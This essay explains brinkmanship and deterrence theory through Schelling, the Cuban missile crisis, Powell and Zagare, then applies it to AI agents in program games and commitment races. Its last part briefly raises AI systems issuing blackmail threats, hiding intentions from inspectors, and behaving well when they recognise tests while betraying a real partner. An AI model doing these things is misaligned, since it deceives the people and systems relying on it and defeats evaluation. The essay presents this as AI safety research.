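If the opponent ignores the threat and no disaster follows, the threat may still work next time. Someone who survives a round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the next round is safer. By contrast, a defender who promised certain retaliation and then did nothing would find it much harder to be believed again.

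The drawback is that the defender often has to run the risk to threaten it. Schelling imagines a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on the driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker won't believe him until the car is going dangerously fast, and even if the hitchhiker gives in at once, throwing the gun out takes a few seconds. The driver therefore has to choose a speed he can tolerate for those few seconds.

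### When nothing will deter the opponent

If a threat were sure to work, its size wouldn't matter, because the defender would never have to carry it out. Schelling says a threat might fail because the defender has misjudged what the opponent wants, the message doesn't get through, or the opponent has already committed itself. In his model, the threat has the same probability of failing whatever its size.

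In the base game, let *t* be the probability that the challenger will attack no matter what the defender threatens. Let *r* be the probability that an attack leads to the explosion; if it doesn't, the defender yields. As before, a challenger who can be deterred holds back if *r* is above 9.1%.

The defender also has to ask whether the threat is worth making. If the challenger attacks anyway, the defender gets −100 with probability *r* and −10 the rest of the time, which averages −(10 + 90*r*). This happens with probability *t*. Otherwise the challenger holds back and the defender gets 0. Without any threat, the challenger attacks and the defender gets −10. The threat is therefore worth making if

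*t* × (10 + 90*r*) < 10.

If the bomb is certain to explode, *r* is 1 and the condition becomes 100*t* < 10, so the bomb is worth having only if *t*, the chance of facing an undeterrable challenger, is below 10%. If the risk of explosion is 10%, the condition is 19*t* < 10, and the threat is worth making as long as *t* is below about 53%.

| Chance that nothing will deter the challenger (*t*) | Risk must be below | Risks that deter and are worth threatening |
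|---|---|---|
| 5% | no limit | 9.1% to 100% |
| 20% | 44.4% | 9.1% to 44.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 9.1% to 11.1% |
| 60% | 7.4% | none |

The usable range disappears when *t* reaches 55%. Above that, any risk large enough to deter a reasonable challenger is too large for the defender to accept, given the chance that the challenger is unreasonable, so the defender does better to yield.

Within the range, the smallest risk that works is best. When *t* is 20%, the defender loses 20 on average with a bomb that is certain to go off, 10 with no threat and 3.8 with a 10% risk.

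The model assumes that a challenger who isn't deterred by a small threat won't be deterred by a bigger one. Schelling says this fits a breakdown in communication better than a population of burglars, some of whom will accept a higher risk of prison than others. Suppose that 10% of challengers are undeterrable, 45% would gain 10 from an attack and 45% would gain 30. Those who would gain 30 hold back only if the risk is above about 23% (30/130). A 10% risk would leave 55% of challengers attacking, and the defender would lose 10.45 on average, which is worse than making no threat. A 25% risk would deter everyone but the undeterrable 10%, and the average loss would fall to 3.25. So a defender who is unsure how much the opponent wants the prize may need to threaten considerably more than the minimum.

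### What each side threatened in October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began to install about 40 nuclear missiles in Cuba, some of which could reach most large American cities. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 and 15 October. President John F. Kennedy's advisers at first discussed only air strikes and an invasion, but then began to favour a naval blockade. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles.

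Kennedy didn't threaten to start a nuclear war if the Soviets refused to remove their missiles. An American attack on Cuba might have led to a Soviet attack on Berlin, which NATO could not have stopped without nuclear weapons, and so to a nuclear war that neither government wanted. The blockade made this sequence more likely without beginning it. Dixit and colleagues write that Kennedy was in effect telling Khrushchev that the longer the blockade lasted, the more likely it was that somebody would make a fatal mistake.

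The Soviets were making threats too. They said the missiles were there to deter an American invasion of Cuba, and Khrushchev also planned to use them in November to force a settlement over Berlin. He said Soviet ships would ignore the blockade, but the Soviet leadership ordered the ships carrying the longer-range missiles to stop or turn back. The Soviet commander in Cuba had orders to resist an attack with everything except nuclear weapons. Moscow twice drafted orders letting him use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion, but sent neither.

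Since the missiles were already arriving, Kennedy had to make Khrushchev reverse a move he had already begun. A threat meant to do that needs a deadline, but Kennedy's speech didn't set one. At the United Nations, the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson told his Soviet counterpart that he would wait for an answer "until hell freezes over". *Brinkmanship*, a chapter on the crisis in the textbook *Games of Strategy*, calls this terrible strategy, because the Soviets could use the time to finish the missile sites.

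On Saturday 27 October, the Americans planned an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday. The president's brother Robert gave the Soviet ambassador a letter demanding an answer within 12 to 24 hours. In it, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and to remove its own missiles from Turkey, as long as the Soviets kept the Turkish part secret. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the missiles.

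He had apparently decided to do so before he received the letter. The Soviet leadership had agreed on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war, and by 25 October it was willing to trade the missiles for a promise not to invade Cuba. Fear of war therefore seems to have influenced the Soviets early, and they spent the following days looking for better terms.

### Risks that nobody had ordered

While the two leaders negotiated, their forces did several things that neither had asked for. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted the blockade to be gentle, but the navy mostly followed its standard procedures. Without the president's permission, the air force general Curtis LeMay sent nuclear bombers past their usual turning points to where Soviet radar would see them. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down another spy plane over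 Cuba, because a local commander had read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. The Cuban leader Fidel Castro told his own gunners to fire on American aircraft and refused a Soviet request to stop.

That same day, a Soviet submarine near the blockade line came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. A member of its crew, Vadim Orlov, said in 2002 that three officers had to agree before it could fire, and that one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. The historian Serhii Plokhy gave a different account in 2021, in which the submarine had already surfaced when American planes dropped flares around it, and its captain thought he was under attack. He ordered the crew to dive and prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov couldn't go below immediately because a signal officer had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. While Arkhipov waited, he saw an American destroyer signalling an apology,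 and he told the captain, who cancelled the order.

The Americans didn't know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, so the torpedo made the crisis more dangerous without putting any more pressure on Kennedy. A secret Doomsday Machine would likewise kill people without deterring anyone. A country practising brinkmanship wants its opponent to fear the whole risk, but in 1962 both leaders were taking some risks they didn't know about.

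Brinkmanship also requires the danger to fall quickly once the opponent gives in. Kennedy's threat depended on his being unable to guarantee peace while the missiles stayed in Cuba, but he had to be able to guarantee it once they were removed. Dixit and colleagues point out that this ability may have been in doubt, because LeMay still wanted to attack Cuba after the Soviets had agreed to remove the missiles. If Khrushchev had believed that Kennedy couldn't restrain his generals, he would have had less reason to comply.

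Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade began, and one account puts his later estimate between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, then working in one of the advisory groups, thought it was between one in 1,000 and one in 100 because he assumed American nuclear superiority would force Khrushchev to back down. He later decided that the senior officials had been right, because he hadn't known how much control they had lost.

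A 20% risk of destruction is twice the highest risk that the defender in the base game should accept to avoid yielding. If Kennedy meant his estimate seriously, he was acting as if leaving the missiles in Cuba would be at least a fifth as bad as nuclear war. He may have believed that yielding was dangerous too, since he expected the Soviets to use the missiles to push the Western powers out of Berlin.

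### Putting numbers on the crisis

The *Brinkmanship* chapter starts with an American threat that is certain to lead to war if the Soviets defy it. The Americans don't know whether the Soviets are "soft" and would rather withdraw than fight, or hard-liners who would rather fight.

| | United States | Soft Soviets | Hard-line Soviets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, and the missiles stay | −2 | 2 | 2 |
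| Threat, and the Soviets withdraw | 1 | −4 | −8 |
| Threat, and the Soviets defy it | −10 | −8 | −4 |

If *p* is the chance that the Soviets are hard-liners, the threat is worth −10*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 11*p*, to the Americans. This is better than −2 only if *p* is below 3/11, or about 27%. The chapter treats Kennedy's estimate of one-third to one-half as his value for *p*. Both figures are above 27%, so a threat of certain war would have been too dangerous.

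The same payoffs can show whether a smaller risk would have worked. Suppose that defiance leads to war with probability *r*, and that otherwise the Americans accept the missiles. Soft Soviets withdraw only if −4 is better than 2 − 10*r*, so *r* has to be above 60%. If *p* is one-third, the Americans can accept any *r* below 75%, so brinkmanship is possible. If *p* is one-half, brinkmanship is impossible because the Americans can accept only an *r* below 37.5%, which is too low to make soft Soviets withdraw.

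The 60% figure is far above the 9.1% in the base game because war is only twice as bad as withdrawal for the soft Soviets. The chapter describes its payoffs as very rough guesswork. The simplest version of the game, in which the Soviets are certain to be soft, depends only on how each side ranks the outcomes, but the range of workable risks depends heavily on the exact payoffs.

Dixit and colleagues treat the crisis as a contest in which both sides make threats. Their game has thirteen steps, one for each day of the crisis, and either side can give in at any step. If neither does, nuclear war breaks out with a probability that rises from 1% on the first day to about 20% in the middle and 100% on the last. A side scores 1 for winning, −1 for losing, and somewhere between 0 and −10 for war. Each side knows its own score for war, but knows only that the other's lies in that range, with every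 value equally likely. Each side therefore has a one in ten chance of being a type that finds war less bad than losing and will never give in.

In equilibrium, the side that fears war most gives in first, so each day that passes leaves tougher players in the game. Suppose that on the last day only players who would lose at most 1.8 from war are left. A player should then give in if its loss from war would be above about 1.34, the square root of 1.8. About a quarter of the remaining players are above that level. A player exactly at that level expects to lose about 0.75 whether it gives in or holds out.

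With these values, the chance of nuclear war over the thirteen days is close to 60%. If the Soviets decided to concede on 22 October, the model implies that they regarded war as only 4.3 times as bad as losing. Dixit and colleagues conclude that both governments either were very hard-line or underestimated the danger until the last two days. They stress that their inputs are guesses, but report similar results when they vary the highest possible cost of war from 5 to 20.

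The result depends heavily on the risk of war entered for each day. Kennedy's 20% was presumably his estimate for the whole crisis, but the model uses a figure of about that size for single days. At 20% a day, the chance of war reaches 49% after three days. The model also has a winner and a loser, while the real crisis ended with a trade. The result of nearly 60% is therefore better evidence of how quickly daily risks add up than of how close the world came to war.

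### Powell's contests of resolve

The American political scientist Robert Powell built the best-known formal model of brinkmanship in a series of articles and in his book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In the model, two states take turns, and each can give in, raise the risk of disaster, or launch an all-out attack. A rational state never launches the attack, because it would bring certain destruction. After each escalation, chance decides whether the disaster happens. If it doesn't, the other state takes its turn.

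Powell defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of disaster it would run in order to prevail instead of giving in. It equals

(value of prevailing − value of giving in) / (value of prevailing − value of disaster).

In the base game, the challenger's resolve is 10/110, or 9.1%. The defender gets 0 by prevailing, −10 by giving in and −100 from the explosion, so its resolve is 10/100, or 10%. If both sides know this, no crisis happens. The challenger doesn't attack because it knows that the defender, which has more resolve, would outlast it.

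Crises happen in Powell's model because each side is unsure of the other's resolve. Suppose the challenger thinks there is a probability *b* that the defender will give in as soon as it attacks. Otherwise the defender will resist, creating a 5% risk of disaster, and the challenger will then back down. The attack is worth 10*b* − 5 × (1 − *b*) on average, which is positive if *b* is above one-third. A challenger that plans to back down if the defender resists can therefore still rationally start a crisis, hoping that the defender is less resolute than it looks.

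If resisting created a 10% risk instead, the challenger would attack only if *b* were above one-half. Crises would happen less often, but each would be more likely to end in disaster.

The side with more resolve doesn't always win. A defender willing to run a 10% risk may still give in if it becomes convinced that the challenger would run a 30% risk. Escalating helps a state convince its opponent of its resolve, because a less determined state would be more likely to stop. Khrushchev had come to see Kennedy as weak after their meeting in Vienna and the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba, both in 1961. In Powell's terms, a low estimate of Kennedy's resolve could have made it reasonable to send the missiles, even though the gamble failed.

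### Threats that a rational player would carry out

Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, objects to the whole tradition that Schelling helped to found. That tradition usually represents a nuclear confrontation as the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and a crash is the worst result for both. Peace corresponds to both drivers swerving, but this isn't an equilibrium, because if one driver is going to swerve, the other does better by driving on. Zagare argues that the tradition can explain the long peace of the Cold War only by assuming that each side is rational when the other deters it and irrational when it threatens retaliation.

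In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) offer a replacement theory in which every player must act rationally at every point. They call a threat capable if carrying it out would leave the opponent worse off than the status quo, and credible only if the threatener would prefer to carry it out. Under Schelling's distinction, such a credible threat would be a warning. The threat of the bomb in the base game is capable but not credible, so the theory predicts that the challenger will attack.

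Zagare shows that deterrence can succeed even without a credible threat from the defender. In his game, the challenger makes a demand, the defender concedes or resists, and the challenger then fights or backs down. Both sides regard fighting as the worst outcome, so the challenger will back down if the defender resists, and the defender can safely resist. The challenger foresees a humiliating retreat and makes no demand. If the challenger would instead rather fight than back down, the defender concedes and deterrence fails. Zagare says earlier writers concentrated so much on the defender's threat that they often missed the importance of the challenger's.

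He also thinks they neglected how satisfied each country was with the existing situation. A satisfied country has no reason to attack, however strong it is. If only the balance of power and the cost of war mattered, the United States would have used its huge nuclear advantage in the 1950s to attack the Soviet Union.

The charge of irrationality is convincing against a threat of deliberate nuclear retaliation, but much less so against the roped climbers, because stepping towards the edge can be rational even though jumping never is. Suppose the challenger has attacked and the defender can create a 5% risk of explosion before deciding whether to yield. The defender's expected payoff is −5 if this makes the challenger withdraw and −14.5 if it doesn't, compared with −10 from yielding at once. Creating the risk is therefore rational if the chance that it makes the challenger withdraw is above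 about 47%.

This reply works only if leaders can lose control. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion among security scholars, points out that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. The events of 1962 show that leaders can lose control of their subordinates, but none of the incidents ended in a nuclear explosion, so they don't show how likely a general war was. If leaders believe they can always stop in time, threatening a risk of disaster will frighten nobody.

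The two theories are closer than the dispute suggests when the players are unsure of each other. In Zagare and Kilgour's models, the challenger may not know whether the defender would prefer to fight. In the base game, the challenger should hold back if it thinks the chance that the defender would prefer to fight is above 9.1%, the same threshold as for a bomb that might go off by accident. The theories differ on the source of the risk, which matters to a government trying to create it. A government using brinkmanship makes the situation harder to control, while one following Zagare and Kilgour looks for a response that it would be willing to choose.

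### Do nuclear threats win concessions?

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another country to give something up or change what it was doing. Threats from nuclear-armed countries were no more likely to succeed than threats from other countries. They argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing disputed territory, and that using them over a limited demand would have such serious consequences for the attacker that its opponents don't expect it.

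Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion the same year in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He studied 52 pairs of opponents in crises between nuclear-armed countries and found that the one with more nuclear weapons was more likely to achieve its goals. He argued that a country with a larger arsenal can run greater risks in brinkmanship because it can destroy more of its enemy's weapons and expects to suffer less in a war. If the defender's loss from the explosion in the base game fell from 100 to 50, its resolve would double from 10% to 20%.

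Both findings could be right, because the studies make different comparisons. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare countries that have nuclear weapons with countries that don't, and most of their cases don't involve a nuclear crisis. Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones after a crisis has begun. His 52 pairs come from only about 20 crises, so a few confrontations count several times. A country with more nuclear weapons also often has a stronger army and economy.

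Neither study can easily count the threats that worked best. If a country is so frightened of a nuclear rival that it never starts a dispute, or gives way before anyone makes a demand, there may be no crisis to record. The recorded cases will then include too many opponents who were unusually determined or doubted the threat, and nuclear weapons will look less useful than they are.

The Cuban crisis is hard to count as evidence for either side. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba. But it also had much stronger conventional forces nearby, and it gave up its own missiles in Turkey and promised not to invade Cuba.

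Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding casts little doubt on the bomb's usefulness to the defender in the base game, who wants only to prevent an attack. They accept that nuclear weapons can deter attacks on the countries that own them. Their evidence casts more doubt on using the same bomb to take something from someone else or to win back a prize already lost.

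## AI programs that can read each other's commitments

The states in Powell's model have to guess at each other's resolve, but one computer program can read another's code before acting. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have used this to study commitments that an opponent can inspect. Some AI safety researchers apply the same theory to advanced AI systems, which might make promises and threats by showing each other how they will decide.

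### Submitting a program instead of a move

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

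In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code and then chooses a move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study of how language models handle such games, defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only their own program.

In 2004 the Israeli computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects if it isn't. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program will defect. The commitment is visible, and the punishment depends on what the opponent submits, as a threat requires.

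Comparing texts is fragile because one extra space in the opponent's code ends cooperation. A program could instead run the opponent's code to see what it does, but if the opponent's program does the same, they will run each other forever and never choose a move. Some researchers avoid this loop by having the program look for a mathematical proof of what the opponent will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that the results can be the opposite of those expected.

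Suppose a program defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other, which is surprising because each must first prove that the other will cooperate. The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. Here the system can prove that the two copies would cooperate if there were a proof that they do. A proof that they cooperate therefore exists, and both programs will find it if they search long enough.

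The same logic leads two copies of a more trusting program to defect against each other, even though each cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. The result is worse if the punishment is a bomb. By the same argument, two copies of a program that detonates only after proving that its opponent will detonate would blow each other up, although such a program sounds purely defensive.

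### Adding a bomb to the Prisoner's Dilemma

The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky added a third move, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either chooses it. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes his account of the game. A player can submit a blackmail program, which defects if the opponent cooperates and chooses Nuke otherwise.

| Opponent's program | What happens | Blackmailer's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
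|---|---|---|---|
| gives in to threats that will be carried out | the opponent cooperates and the blackmailer defects | 3 | 0 |
| always defects | the blackmailer presses Nuke | −100 | −100 |
| the same blackmail program | both press Nuke | −100 | −100 |

The pliable opponent cooperates because 0 is better than −100. Against a program that always defects, the threat fails, and the blackmailer gets −100 instead of the 1 it could have had by defecting. When two blackmail programs meet, each can read that the other never cooperates, so both press Nuke.

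*Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an older version of the game, in which a baron can predict how a countess will respond to any strategy he adopts, while she treats his strategy as fixed. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and a lone defector gets 5. Without a bomb, the baron's ability to commit helps them both. He does best by copying whatever she does, so she cooperates and they get 3 each. With a bomb, he does best by threatening to destroy them both unless she cooperates, and then defecting, so he gets 5 and she gets nothing.

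### Why the bomb does not settle the outcome

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games. Under this theorem, any outcome that the game's moves can produce is also the outcome of some program equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least its security level. Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, define a player's security level as the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In 2010 Adam Kalai and colleagues extended this kind of result to other conditional commitments.

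The proof generalises Tennenholtz's first program. The players' programs produce the chosen outcome if each finds the expected code in the other. If one player submits a different program, the other's program punishes that player by holding them to their security level. The chosen outcome is at least as good for each player as their security level, so neither gains by switching.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by defecting, so no program equilibrium gives either player less than 1. The opponent can also hold that player to 1 by defecting. If the programs can use a shared coin toss to choose an outcome, the most one player can average is 2.5. This happens when they choose with equal probability between mutual cooperation and the outcome in which that player alone defects, which leaves the other player with an average of 1.

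Adding Nuke lowers both security levels to −100, because either player can now inflict that payoff on the other, whatever the other does. The outcomes in which either player gets 3 and the other gets 0 become equilibria. Mutual destruction is also an equilibrium, because if both programs always press Nuke, neither player can improve its payoff by submitting a different program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives the general rule that programs which always make the moves of an ordinary equilibrium form a program equilibrium, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

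The bomb therefore widens the range of possible payoffs from between 1 and 2.5 to between −100 and 3, without giving the players a reason to expect one equilibrium over another. Each player would like the one in which it gets 3, but if both submit blackmail programs, both get −100. Backward induction can't remove these threats, because neither player has a choice to make after submitting its program. It removed the empty threat from the base game because the defender still had a choice to make after an attack.

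Deng and Conitzer's own theorem is about players who take turns giving up moves, as countries do when they disarm in stages. In one of their examples, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim gets 0. There is also a move that hurts both players. Suppose the first player gives up the right to defect. If the second still defects, the first will reply with the move that hurts both, and each will get 0.5. The second player therefore does better to give up defection too, and then both cooperate.

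This works because the first player prefers 0.5 to the 0 it would get by cooperating with a defector, so the painful move serves as a warning. If we replace that move with Nuke, the first player would rather take 0 than −100, so the second can safely keep defecting. A smaller punishment that a player would choose to use can therefore be more useful than a bomb, unless the players can commit to using the bomb.

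### Racing to commit first

In a program game, both players submit their programs at the same time. If one player could commit first and show its program to the other, blackmail would work, because the second player's best reply would be to cooperate and accept a payoff of 0. Each player therefore wants to commit first.

In 2019 the American AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described this as a commitment race. He was concerned with agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any threat it believes. What each agent knows when it commits matters more than which commits first. An agent that learns of the other's threat before committing has reason to give in, even if it learned of the threat only by predicting what the other would do. Each agent is therefore under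 pressure to commit early, before it has thought very much.

Kokotajlo's example of a disaster involves two AI systems that both commit to punishing bullies severely, with slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Suppose they have to share ten hours on a computer. The first system values each hour at 1. The second values each hour at 2 but can use only five of them. Economists have several formulas for a fair division:

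- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains. It gives each system five hours, for payoffs of 5 and 10.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have had, which here is 10 for both. The first system gets 6 hours and 40 minutes, the second gets 3 hours and 20 minutes, and each scores about 6.7.

If the first system has committed to fighting anyone who gives it less than the second formula does, and the second system has done the same with the first formula, they will fight, each treating the other as a bully.

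People seldom get into this kind of trouble, partly because they find it hard to bind themselves for life. Kokotajlo thought AI systems might find it much easier, since they could change their own code. An agent can reduce the danger by adding exceptions to its commitment, such as one for opponents with a reasonable standard of fairness that it hadn't considered. But working out the right exceptions takes time, and an agent trying to commit first has little of it. An exception for opponents who will attack regardless would also reward them for being set on attacking. Kokotajlo wasn't sure how serious the problem was, and later wrote that he expected AI systems to handle it better than people do.

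### Behaving like a rock

Yudkowsky thinks rational agents would stay out of the race by not responding to threats. He argues that an agent should do "at least as well for itself as a rock", because imitating a rock is easy. Nobody has a reason to threaten a rock, since it can't give in. The blackmailer in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma threatens only because it predicts that the opponent's program will respond by cooperating. A program can gain 1 by responding to offers to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but responding to threats only gives others a reason to blackmail it. This is close to Parfit's advice to become a threat-ignorer who keeps promises.

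Yudkowsky makes an exception for an opponent that wants to punish a particular way of making decisions and will accept a loss to do it. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* replies that a blackmailer could have a good reason to do this. If it occasionally destroys a "rock", meaning a player that won't back down, its other victims will stay convinced that surrender is their best option. The blackmailer is then a rock too, and the target must choose between cooperating with it and dying.

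We can test this with the payoffs of the game. Suppose a blackmailer threatens everyone and carries out every failed threat, and let *s* be the share of players who refuse to give in. The blackmailer gets 3 from each of the others, so its average payoff is

3 × (1 − *s*) − 100*s* = 3 − 103*s*.

If it cooperated with everyone instead, it would get 2. Blackmail is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is below 1/103, or just under 1%.

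Whether a player does better by refusing depends on *f*, the share of blackmailers who will carry out their threats against anyone. The rest threaten only players who would give in, and they cooperate with everyone else. Refusing is worth 2 × (1 − *f*) − 100*f*, or 2 − 102*f*. A player who always gives in gets 0, because everyone exploits it. Refusing is therefore better as long as *f* is below about 2%.

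So a player does better by refusing if fully committed blackmailers are rare, and by becoming such a blackmailer if refusers are rare. Yudkowsky's comparison with a rock cannot by itself settle which will be rare, because both sides can use it. There are some reasons to expect refusal to win. Each player who refuses makes blackmail less rewarding and so protects the others, whereas two blackmailers who meet destroy each other. A blackmailer killed by its own bomb also can't collect from the victims it hoped to impress. But these reasons depend on which other players exist, and an AI system that commits early may not know that.

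### When a demand might be fair

An agent that refuses threats also has to recognise them. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is giving a warning, not a threat, and an agent that ignored it would lose its house. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that has rolled onto the road by itself. Supporters of refusal would treat the boulder differently if someone had put it there to make drivers swerve, so blackmailers have a reason to make their threats look like natural obstacles. A company can likewise make its offer look like a fixed obstacle by sending a representative who has no authority to change it.

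Bargaining is harder still, because the two sides may honestly disagree about what is fair. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide 10 dollars, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Someone who thinks an equal split is fair could refuse anything below 5 dollars, but would then get nothing from a proposer who sincerely thinks 4 dollars is a fair offer.

Yudkowsky proposed accepting an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer doesn't profit from making it. If the proposer offers 4 dollars and keeps 6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than 5 dollars on average and would have done better by offering an equal split.

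| Offer to the responder | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with a probability just under | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83.3% | about $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71.4% | about $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.5% | about $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 55.6% | about $0.56 |

In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, a blackmailer can gain 1 over mutual cooperation but risks losing 102. By the formula from the base game, the target can make the threat unprofitable by refusing with a probability above 1/103, which is a form of brinkmanship against the blackmailer.

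The target can therefore give in about 99% of the time and still leave the blackmailer no reason to threaten it. If a blackmailer threatens it anyway, the target loses about 1 on average, whereas it would lose 100 if it always refused. That makes the policy much safer than strict refusal when a few blackmailers are fully committed.

This strategy is harder to carry out than it looks. The target needs to know how much the blackmailer would gain and lose. The target also needs a random device that it can't control, because once the threat has arrived, it would do better to give in every time. A blackmailer who suspects that the target will give in even when the device tells it to refuse won't be deterred.

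Honest disagreement also remains dangerous. In the example of the shared computer, suppose both systems get −100 if they fail to agree. The second demands its five hours, which are worth 10 to it, but the first thinks the second deserves only 6.7. The first should accept with a probability just under 106.7/110, so there is about a 3% chance of disaster, even though neither system is trying to exploit the other. If they had the same dispute 23 times, the chance of at least one disaster would be just over 50%.

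The second system could also punish the first for its idea of fairness, just as the first punishes demands that it thinks are unfair. If each hopes that the other will adjust, neither has a reason to go first. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid this standoff, but he has acknowledged that he doesn't have a general theory that implies the solution.

### Making a failed threat less destructive

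Since no policy rules out a failed threat, some researchers have looked for ways to make failure less harmful. In 2017 and 2018, Tobias Baumann wrote about surrogate goals. An agent adopts an extra goal that it doesn't really care about, such as keeping a worthless island intact, and responds to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats against its own survival. If the island is slightly easier to threaten, a blackmailer will threaten it instead. If the threat fails, the blackmailer blows up the island and the agent loses nothing that matters to it.

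Suppose a blackmailer demands 10 from a target that refuses 5% of the time, and both lose 100 when a refusal sets off the bomb. On average, the blackmailer gains 4.5 and the target loses 14.5. Now suppose the blackmailer threatens the island instead, and loses 99 by carrying out the threat while the target loses nothing. The blackmailer's average gain rises slightly to 4.55, and the target's average loss falls to 9.5.

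The blackmailer still has to lose almost as much as before, or it would make many more threats. If it lost only 1 by blowing up the island, it would gain on average from demanding 10 even if the target refused 90% of the time. Surrogate goals therefore work better for threats that mainly hurt the target than for a bomb that destroys both sides.

Both sides have to take part if the blackmailer is to be protected as well. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied safe Pareto improvements, in which players give new instructions to the representatives who will act for them. The change is "safe" if, no matter how the representatives would have played, it leaves every player at least as well off as before, so nobody has to estimate how likely a conflict is. For example, both players in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma could instruct their programs to treat a harmless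 signal as if it were Nuke. The programs would make the same threats and concessions as before, but two blackmail programs that met would exchange signals and then both defect, scoring 1 each instead of −100.

However, a player who knows about the harmless signal may choose a more aggressive program. If a failed threat leaves the blackmailer with a payoff of 1, blackmail is more profitable than cooperation as long as fewer than half of its opponents refuse. With a real bomb, that threshold is 1%. Pliable players would lose, and if they also turned to blackmail, so would everyone they used to cooperate with. The arrangement is safe only if both sides choose programs as they would have with a real bomb, and each would have to prove this to the other.

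### Can a real AI system prove what it will do?

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) moves the theory somewhat closer to real negotiations. The model is part of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research on conflict between AI systems. While two AI systems prepare to bargain, each may commit itself fully or partly, for example by promising never to accept less than half, and may choose whether to learn about the other's commitments. Bargaining begins once each knows which program the other has settled on. If one demands 50% and the other 70%, each does whatever its program prescribes for a failed negotiation, which may be to fight.

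The systems in this model can commit at different times and add to their commitments as they learn more. A system that can't yet commit to a sophisticated program may temporarily stop receiving information, so that the other gains nothing by committing early to a high demand. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because the other may do the same. He also doesn't assume that the systems will reach any equilibrium, which seems sensible because the folk theorem allows so many.

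DiGiovanni does assume that all commitments are fully credible. He expects partly credible ones to make little difference to which measures against conflict are most promising. The abilities he lists, such as using interpretability tools to verify a commitment, are ones that AI systems might develop. (Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI system works internally.)

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (Leskelä, 2020) gives several reasons to doubt that AI systems will be able to read each other well enough. The theory of program games assumes that a program's code reveals what it will do. But developers train modern systems in large, complicated environments instead of writing down the systems' goals, and the result is more like a brain than a list of rules. Humans can draw on a shared evolutionary history when they judge each other's honesty, but AI systems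 trained in different ways by different developers may have little in common.

Before rebuilding itself to be easy to read, a system could change something in its surroundings that would let it escape the commitment. A more capable system might also hide its intentions from a less capable inspector. And reading a robot's program is not enough if something else can press the button.

Several AI systems could jointly build a much more powerful one to check their commitments. Leskelä thinks this might take more resources than the commitments are worth, and that even the more powerful system might be unable to check them. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and still don't understand the nervous system of a worm that has 302. One reader objected that researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are, so they lack information that AI systems could give each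 other. Another suggested that AI systems could run copies of each other in imaginary situations, such as an opportunity to betray a partner, and see what the copies do. They wouldn't need to interpret each other's code, but a system that could recognise such tests might behave well in them and still betray a real partner.

Leskelä expects threats to be harder to verify than offers of cooperation, because checking a commitment takes effort from both sides and the target of a threat has little reason to help. A kidnapper can't easily hire a lawyer to draw up a contract that obliges him to kill his hostages. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because an outsider may be able to see how they work without understanding the system that built them. These devices work well for destructive threats but badly for complicated agreements, so an AI system might find it easier to prove that it has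 wired up a bomb than to prove that it will share a computer fairly.

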